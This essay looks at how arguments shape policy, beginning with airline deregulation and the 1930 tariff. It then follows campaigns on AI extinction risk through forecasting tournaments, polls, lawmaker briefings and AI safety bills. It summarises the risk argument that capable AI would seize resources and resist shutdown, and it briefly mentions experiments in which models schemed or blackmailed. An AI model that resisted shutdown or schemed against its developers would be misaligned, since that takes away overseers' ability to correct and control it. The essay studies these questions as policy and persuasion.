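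The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why a proposal can stall for years and then pass quickly. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed officials, legislative staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport in Washington. He described three largely independent processes. Events and statistics draw attention to problems. Specialists develop proposals and criticise each other's, and the ones that survive tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists. Political conditions also change, through events such as an election or a shift in the national mood.

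A major change becomes likely when all three come together in what Kingdon called a policy window. A bridge collapse or a new president may open one. Windows close quickly, because attention moves on or officials feel they have done enough. Nobody has time to design a good proposal from nothing, so officials take one that already exists. Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs" are the people who keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem is in the news.

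On this account, an argument made years before a decision can matter a great deal, even if it has no visible effect at the time. It can persuade other specialists, expose weaknesses in the proposal and make an unfamiliar idea seem ordinary, a process that Kingdon's interviewees called "softening up". An experiment that measured legislators' positions a month after a briefing would miss these effects.

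A weakness of this account is that windows are much easier to recognise afterwards than to predict, so an advocate whose argument has failed can say that the window has not yet opened. Advocates can guard against this by checking whether specialists who disagreed at first are changing their minds, and whether the proposal has improved in response to objections. If neither has happened after several years, the argument itself may be bad.

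### Airlines and tariffs

Two episodes in American history show that a strong case from economists can have very different results. From 1938, the federal Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Economists began criticising this system in the 1950s. Their best evidence came from airlines that the board did not regulate because they flew only within California. These airlines charged roughly half as much as airlines on interstate routes of similar length.

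The idea had little political support until the mid-1970s, when inflation made high prices a national problem. Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, held hearings on airline fares in 1975, with the help of the law professor Stephen Breyer. President Gerald Ford, a Republican, proposed deregulation, and his Democratic successor, Jimmy Carter, made the economist Alfred Kahn chairman of the board in 1977. Kahn allowed discounts and opened routes under the existing law, so Congress could see how competition worked before voting on it. Most airlines had opposed the change, but United, the largest, supported it. Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978.

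In *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk gave much of the credit for airline deregulation to economists' ideas, because the reform defeated well-organised companies and unions on behalf of passengers who had barely organised. The economist Sam Peltzman later offered a rival explanation, that regulation was no longer very profitable for the airlines, so they had less to defend. Both may be partly right. Weaker resistance would help explain why the reform could pass, but not why Congress chose the remedy economists had been recommending for two decades.

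Economists failed to stop the Smoot-Hawley bill, which raised taxes on thousands of imports. In May 1930, 1,028 of them signed a petition against it. They warned that it would raise prices and provoke other countries to retaliate, and asked President Herbert Hoover to veto it if Congress passed it. The Senate approved the final bill by 44 votes to 42, Hoover signed it on June 17, and other countries retaliated.

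The petitioners had strong arguments and broad agreement among economists, so neither explains the difference. But they acted late. The House had passed its version a year earlier and the Senate had passed its own in March, after months of bargaining in which members supported duties on each other's local products. A legislator who changed his mind in May would have had to break those bargains. The Republicans, who controlled Congress and the presidency, had also promised higher tariffs in the 1928 election. Airline reformers, by contrast, had allies in both parties, an agency that could act before Congress did, and a working example in California.

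Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. Because the Senate vote was close, the petition may have changed a few minds without changing the result. The economists' argument also survived the defeat. Cordell Hull, who had long argued in Congress for lower tariffs, became secretary of state in 1933, after the Democrats won the presidency. The next year, Congress let the president cut tariffs through agreements with other countries, which took many of the decisions away from the legislators who had traded votes over them in 1930.

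## Making the case for AI risk to experts and the public

The economists who petitioned against the tariff in 1930 could cite the effects of earlier tariffs, but people who warn of extinction risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans, have no earlier case to cite. They have to persuade with a chain of reasoning about systems that don't exist yet. They have made this case to AI experts, skilled forecasters and, especially since 2023, the public.

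### The argument and its most disputed step

The argument starts from the premise that companies are trying to build superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) and may succeed within decades. They train such systems on data instead of writing their rules by hand, so they can't be sure what goals a system will end up with. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable system would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown. If its goals conflicted with human survival, people would probably fail to stop it, because it would be better than they are at strategy, persuasion and technology. Everyone could then die, either because the system removed them as a threat or because it used up what they need to live. Competition makes it likely that somebody will build such a system before anyone knows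 how to make it safe.

Critics most often reject the step about goals, because they expect even very capable AI to remain a tool that does what people ask and that people can turn off. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. They think these forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate the complexity of the real world.

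A researcher can think the danger is real without thinking it is imminent. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 1,321 AI researchers were asked in a 2023 survey to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates by well-known experts that range from 0 percent (Yann LeCun) through about 50 percent (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky). LeCun and Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI.

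### Whether informed people come to agree

If the argument were plainly sound or plainly unsound, informed people who discussed it long enough might agree about it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The others were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years away. Participants estimated the chances of various disasters, explained their reasoning and could earn money for persuading others.

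The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

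Much of this discussion was superficial. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled hastily written notes, waits of more than a week for a reply, and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous members. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

The institute's much more intensive follow-up, in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The worried participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31.

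At the start, the median worried participant saw a 25 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The median sceptic put it at 0.10 percent. By the end, the figures were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

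Measured in percentage points, the sceptics look more immovable than they may have been. Their final estimate of 0.12 percent is odds of about 1 to 830, while the worried group's 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, about 200 times higher. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would move the sceptics only from 0.12 to 0.36 percent, and they would need about five independent pieces of evidence that strong to reach 20 percent. Their actual shift corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

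### What divided the two groups

The sceptics and the worried group could each summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap between them. They also agreed that AI would probably surpass humans at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90 percent chance and the worried group 88 percent.

The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed humans at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. But their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40 and 30 percent respectively.

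In making these forecasts, the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of AI systems behaving dangerously. Advocates who improve the theoretical argument may therefore do little to persuade this kind of sceptic.

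Demonstrations might not settle the matter soon either. One of the most informative questions the groups found was whether independent testers would report by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5, on average.

The project included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how the argument affects someone hearing it for the first time. Its result is also less unusual than it may seem. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no, and most of the others said it was complicated.

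The tournament ended just before the release of ChatGPT, and AI has since progressed faster than most participants expected. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute checked the 38 tournament questions that had been resolved. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The specialists had given that outcome a probability of 8.6 percent, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, the specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.

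The worried group can fairly count this as support for its view of how fast AI would improve, but it doesn't settle the dispute about goals. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and good forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than bad ones. The next large set of questions will resolve in 2030.

### Why AI experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and thought people could always switch it off, while others expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Even so, 77 percent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

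Many of the experts surveyed were barely familiar with the argument for AI risk. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems with different goals would seek the same things, such as resources and survival. Among experts who knew about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved system, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

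Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, explaining the research could reduce scepticism, but the evidence is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the view that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. Part of the correlation may arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration learned the arguments thoroughly and remained sceptical, although most of them were forecasters, not AI researchers.

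Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages. One was a warning by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and another, the control, was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per passage. With groups that small, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least about one point on a five-point scale, far more than a short text usually achieves. No passage had a dramatic effect, but the experiment was too small to show which works best.

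### Letters, a book and paid videos

Campaigners have also taken the case to the public in several ways, each based on a different idea of what changes minds. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to step in if the laboratories refused. The idea was that companies would have to respond publicly to a specific request from prominent people. Thousands signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but the laboratories did not pause.

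The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, asked for much less that May. Its one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It was short enough for people who agreed on little else to sign, and it let experts who worried privately see how many others did too. But the statement gives no reasons, so it persuades only people who trust those who signed it. A later poll suggests that some people don't trust them, since 26 percent of Americans thought AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt.

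Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the reasons at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They wanted general readers to follow the whole argument and conclude that governments must stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. The next month, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories ranged from Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Such a list makes it harder for voters to associate the issue with one party, and the research on party cues suggests that this matters a good deal.

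In 2026 campaigners put more effort into videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley, California, whose members had to devote 60 percent of their content to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary on the threat from superhuman AI, has 5.8 million views on YouTube. Campaigners think most people have never heard the argument and will listen to someone they already watch. "There's this massive awareness gap with the public," said Andrea Miotti, who runs the British nonprofit ControlAI.

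Paying established creators clearly increases exposure. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while an episode of the popular series SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. Another creator's video about an experiment on an Anthropic chatbot flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, which got more people to click and took it to 10 million views. But view counts don't show whether any viewers changed their minds about AI. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, said he takes the warnings seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

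### What tests of the messages found

The largest controlled test examined whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, a common objection to these campaigns. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, each with an opening passage, on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation), or its benefits. A control group read no headlines.

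The warnings about extinction led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

Reading about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which was close to statistically significant. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. A drop as large as the earlier one would probably have shown up. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than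 existential ones.

This is good evidence that hearing about extinction doesn't stop people from worrying about bias or deepfakes. But it answers only part of the objection, because a respondent can rate both dangers highly, while editors and legislators have limited space and time to give them. The experiments did not examine how editors and legislators divide their attention. They also tested responses to headlines, and people may respond differently to the full argument.

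Kestin and Soares measured the effect of the full argument, though without a control group. In March 2026, Soares presented the book's case at Harvard University for 13 minutes. Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 gave their views both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, and their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

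| Familiarity with the argument beforehand | People | Estimate rose (percent) | Estimate fell (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 20 |

This pattern fits the idea that people respond mainly to what they have not heard before, which would also help explain why the tournament's specialists and superforecasters hardly moved. But Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, and the people at Harvard had chosen to attend a talk about the end of humanity. They answered the same question twice in about an hour, with an obvious hint about which way their answers should go. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed. The study also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just learned a lot might have underestimated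 how much they knew before.

### What the polls can and cannot show

Polls appear to differ widely on how many Americans fear that AI will end humanity. The four in the table are from YouGov (2025), The Argument (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026), Politico (reported in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026), and the Quinnipiac University Poll (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

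| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, June 2025 | How concerned people were about AI causing the end of the human race | 43 percent very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI | 27 percent said likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | How great the chance was that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds said at least "moderate" |
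| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned people were that future AI could threaten human survival | 73 percent very or somewhat concerned |

The polls in the first and last rows asked different questions, so the 30-point difference between them doesn't show that fear rose by that much in 15 months. More people will agree that AI "could" threaten survival than that it will end the human race. The middle rows don't show that belief more than doubled over the summer either, since someone who sees a moderate chance of extinction may not call it likely. A 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll found that a majority thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, roughly twice The Argument's figure for the following year, but that difference doesn't show that fear fell by half.

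The word "concerned" is a particular problem because it mixes how likely people think something is with how bad they think it would be. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." He could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that he was very concerned and tell The Argument that extinction was unlikely.

Numerical estimates of extinction risk also depend on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public alongside its tournament, people who gave the risk as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages, the difference between 1 in 20 million and 5 percent. Many people probably have no particular number in mind and base their answer on the form of the question.

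Answers to policy questions also depend on the choices offered. In the Politico poll, 48 percent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing development. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A campaign for a halt can therefore cite support from nearly half the public or less than a third, depending on whether the pollster offered a milder option.

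Measuring a trend in opinion requires asking the same question repeatedly, as YouGov has done. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

A persuasive argument that reached everyone should have moved both groups, since people on opposite sides usually respond to the same message in the same direction. Liberals may have heard more warnings, or may have reacted to the Trump administration's alliance with parts of the AI industry. Some of the change may also reflect a shift in who calls themselves liberal, because the polls did not follow the same people. Concern about extinction now differs by political side in a way it did not in 2023. The Politico poll found a smaller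 gap, with 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk.

The timing makes it hard to credit any particular campaign. YouGov found that concern among all Americans rose from 37 percent in March 2025 to 43 percent in June, barely more than sampling error could produce. Any real rise in those months came before the book and the superintelligence statement.

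Broader attitudes to AI have changed less. In September 2026, 53 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and was still 52 percent in June 2026. The rise followed the release of ChatGPT and coincided with the first open letters, so the polls can't separate their effects. Most of the public's negativity predates the funded videos of 2026, which weakens the claim by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" is to blame for it.

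### Believing it without making it a priority

Belief in the danger has not made AI a leading political issue. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Even among voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, more than nine in ten did not name it. Voters who held this belief but did not name AI made up a quarter of everyone polled.

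There are several ways to make sense of such answers, even if they seem absurd. One voter may expect extinction in a distant century. Another may think that no politician could prevent it. A third may have agreed with a statement that she had never considered before and soon forgot. An advocate might move the first voter with evidence about how fast AI is improving and the second with a workable proposal, but the third has yet to engage with the argument.

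The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who campaign on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction lowest among potential concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own.

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger from AI will stay theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how badly the issue would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make voters care as much about AI. Their poll predates September 2026, when warnings about rogue AI agents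 and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon put the subject in the news, so voters may now give AI a higher priority.

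## Making the case for AI risk to lawmakers

Lawmakers can act on a danger that few voters put first, so some campaigners take the case for AI risk directly to them. They have little time to make it. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, estimated how long a congressional staffer can spend on one proposal in a year. Someone who works 3,000 hours and covers six areas of policy, each with 20 topics and 25 proposals per topic, has

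3,000 ÷ (6 × 20 × 25) = 1 hour.

Interruptions reduce that to 20 or 30 minutes, and the staffer may spend much of it finding out how AI works.

### Inside a briefing

ControlAI, the British nonprofit that sponsors videos about AI risk, gets more of lawmakers' time by asking for it repeatedly. Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, described the method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) and a sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The group had no contacts in Parliament, so she emailed members who had never heard of it and kept writing until they answered. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians themselves and 14 to their staff alone. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and more than four in five of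 the first 70 people she briefed knew AI mainly from occasional use of a chatbot.

A briefing lasts about 45 minutes. García Martínez opens by showing the lawmaker the one-sentence statement from 2023 and its list of signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies. If she opened by asserting that AI could cause human extinction, she would have to prove it to someone who has no reason to trust her. After seeing the list, most lawmakers want to know what worries these people, and she explains that AI is "grown, not built", so even experts often can't tell why a model does what it does. She backs this up with an experiment in which models schemed against their developers' intentions.

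She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before anyone uses them. The analogy supports putting the burden of proof on developers, but it gives less guidance on how they could meet it without reliable tests for AI.

At the end of a briefing, she asks the lawmaker to sign a public statement. She treats a signature as the best evidence that the briefing worked, because lawmakers are too polite to tell her when she has wasted their time.

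### What the briefings yielded

By May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed. A year later ControlAI had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and put its success rate at nearly one in two. These figures appear in a comparison with other campaigns. One of its co-authors, lgonza, belongs to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff helped to found. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

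The organisation has since expanded abroad. ControlAI (2026) reported in March that it had briefed 279 lawmakers in all, and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. By November it had briefed over 135 Canadian lawmakers, more than 40 of whom publicly backed its Canadian statement. One MP signed the *Campaign Statement* on behalf of every Bloc Québécois MP, so the total depends on whether that signature counts as one supporter or about twenty. Canadian committees have also held hearings on the subject, and House of Commons of Canada records show a witness asking the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat that could cause extinction. But according to *The Remarkable Story of AIGS Canada*, an account of another group that briefs Canadian officials, superintelligence has "yet to become a political priority in Ottawa".

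A lawmaker's signature can also mean less than it seems to. The British statement first says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, which is true whether or not they are right. It then says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. A Labour member could sign because this was already party policy, and a Conservative could sign to point out that Labour had not delivered. Most signers probably accept that the danger is serious, but they could sign without thinking extinction likely. The Canadian statement goes further and calls for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

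### Why the count can't show what persuaded them

ControlAI's requests certainly led to the signatures, because lawmakers could not have signed a statement they hadn't seen. It is much harder to tell whether the argument persuaded them to sign.

Lawmakers who accept a meeting about extinction may already be worried. Others may sign because they respect the names on the list, colleagues have signed, or constituents have written to them. ControlAI's own accounts suggest that all of this happened. García Martínez writes that support grew steadily until the campaign had 40 to 50 backers, then grew faster as supporters introduced colleagues and new signers felt less exposed. She also credits the spread of sexual deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these produced five to ten signatures.

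Some supporters had no briefing. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, and its 48.5 percent success rate covers only people who had not already backed the campaign. If that rate applied to 160 different lawmakers, the meetings would account for about 78 signatures, leaving about 47 that came some other way.

The comparison with eight other British campaigns is about how quickly ControlAI gained supporters. It gained about 94 a year, while Zero Hour, a small climate campaign, gained about 45. The People's Pledge, which sought a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in its first year. ControlAI had fewer political connections than these campaigns, so its speed is impressive. But the campaigns asked for different things at different times, and the eight selected were well known and fairly successful. The comparison also doesn't show what the same lawmakers would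 have done if ControlAI had never contacted them.

The paper acknowledges this gap, but argues that ControlAI must have been the main cause because Britain was the only country where so many legislators had spoken out about extinction. Other countries are a weak comparison group, because Britain had also hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and set up a government institute to test AI models, so its politicians had other reasons to take an interest.

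ControlAI could better measure the effect of its invitations by randomising their order. Suppose it approached a random half of 600 lawmakers now and the rest six months later. Comparing signatures would be unfair because the second group would not yet have had a chance to sign, but an assistant could count how many lawmakers in each group raised superintelligence in Parliament during those six months. If 10 percent of the first group did so and 2 percent of the second, the estimated effect of an invitation would be 8 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 12.

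Even that would measure the effect of the whole approach, including the famous names and the follow-up emails. To isolate the effect of the argument, ControlAI would have to show some lawmakers only the list of signatories and give others the explanation as well. With 80 lawmakers in each group and about half of them signing, it could reliably detect only differences of about 22 percentage points or more, so a legislature may have too few members for a precise answer.

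Most of ControlAI's supporters also do not decide government policy. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, companies and others promoting AI had at least 530 recorded meetings about it with British ministers, while ControlAI had about one.

### The Center for AI Policy, and whether research or advocacy is the bottleneck

The Center for AI Policy tried a similar approach in Washington and closed in 2025, when it ran out of money. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers and ran eight briefings on subjects such as cybersecurity and the workforce. They drafted a bill that would require developers to have a licence and to let independent auditors evaluate their most powerful models. Three congressional offices accepted the group's changes to their own bills, one of which gave a safety office more power.

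Nobody knows how much difference this made. The group had hired too quickly and put some people in roles that didn't suit them, and two founding members left early. Its defenders also blame donors, who find it easier to judge a research paper than a relationship with a Senate office. The closure is poor evidence about whether the argument persuades legislators, since it was funders who turned the group down.

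It did sharpen a dispute among people who worry about AI risk over where their money should go. Green-Lowe estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be the other way round. He modelled the value of the movement's work as

value = Q × P,

where Q is the quality of its policy ideas and P is the power of its advocacy. If P is close to zero, excellent ideas achieve almost nothing. Suppose 100 people work in the field, and that Q and P each rise in proportion to the number assigned to them. With 75 researchers and 25 advocates the product is 1,875, and with 50 of each it is 2,500, a third more.

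Green-Lowe argues that a good technical idea for AI safety will spread by itself because engineers want AI that follows instructions. He says a policy idea that would take money or power from companies won't, because they have a reason to resist it. García Martínez quotes his figure that Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. She is less concerned about the exact ratio but agrees that advocacy needs more people.

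The best argument for caution is that Q in the formula can be negative, as it might be for a law that required unreliable tests, and then stronger advocacy does more harm. Funders also worry that clumsy lobbying could make the issue partisan. Power and quality are linked too, because an advocate whose claims don't hold up under questioning loses both.

Whether informing lawmakers or doing more research would help more probably depends on the proposal. Lawmakers have long known how to protect whistleblowers, but in December 2024 at least five congressional offices were surprised to hear that existing laws didn't cover employees of AI developers, so telling them was more useful than another study. A duty to test for dangerous abilities still depends on research, because a legislator who agrees to it will want to know which tests to require.

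### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

In 2024 the California senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the first major American bill aimed at preventing catastrophic harm from AI. Two narrower laws followed, and comparing the three gives a rough test of whether those two passed because of better arguments or weaker opposition.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
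| **Main duties** | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors, be able to shut models down | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| **Opponents** | OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capitalists, several Democrats in Congress | Mainly trade associations; Anthropic endorsed it | Trade associations and a political fund backed by AI investors |
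| **What sponsors gave up** | A new state agency, criminal penalties for false statements, most lawsuits before any harm | Liability for catastrophes, shutdown and audit duties | A ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and most of the proposed fines |
| **Outcome** | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 | Governor signed it, September 2025 | Governor signed it, December 2025 |

Supporters changed their argument along with the duties. For SB 1047, they argued that companies capable of causing a catastrophe should have to prevent it and answer for it in court. Opponents replied that nobody could foresee every misuse of a model, and that the threat of lawsuits would stop companies from releasing models for others to modify. For SB 53, Wiener could argue that companies should publish and follow safety plans of the kind several had already promised voluntarily. Companies that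 claimed to be doing this already would have difficulty calling it unworkable.

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. But SB 53, which he signed, also applied only to models trained with enormous computing power, and it put its main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. If the size of the models had been his decisive objection, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. SB 53's lighter duties and the weaker opposition to it better explain why he changed his position.

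Arguments from a critic of SB 1047 helped shape the duties in SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed the bill. In June 2025 the group recommended public disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener revised SB 53 to match.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after its sponsors agreed to weaken it to roughly match California's law. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Catastrophic harm remained the central focus of all three bills. The evidence suggests that arguments about catastrophe helped put the issue on legislators' agenda and keep it there, while company opposition strongly influenced how strict the laws were.

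A well-timed argument can still matter when one vote is in doubt. In mid-2025 Senator Ted Cruz pushed for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican who had campaigned on protecting children online, agreed to a five-year version with exceptions for child safety laws. Lawyers explained that the exceptions would probably not protect those laws, and more than a hundred children's groups urged her to reject the deal. She withdrew her support, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. The legal analysis showed that the compromise would probably fail by her own standard, but the groups were pressing her at the same time, so nobody can say which mattered more.

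### September to December 2026

The events of autumn 2026 are harder to untangle, because many things happened within a few weeks.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Senate majority leader John Thune says a bill he is writing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar will address "catastrophic risks". Six House members from both parties propose security audits for powerful AI models. |
| September 8 | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, soon agrees with his warning. |
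| September 9 | California's governor signs a law on independent AI auditors. |
| September 10 | President Trump says he has no concerns about AI causing human extinction. |
| September 29 | Trump and AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord. |
| November 3 | Democrats win the midterm elections. |
| December 4 | Three major federal proposals on advanced AI are pending. None is law. |

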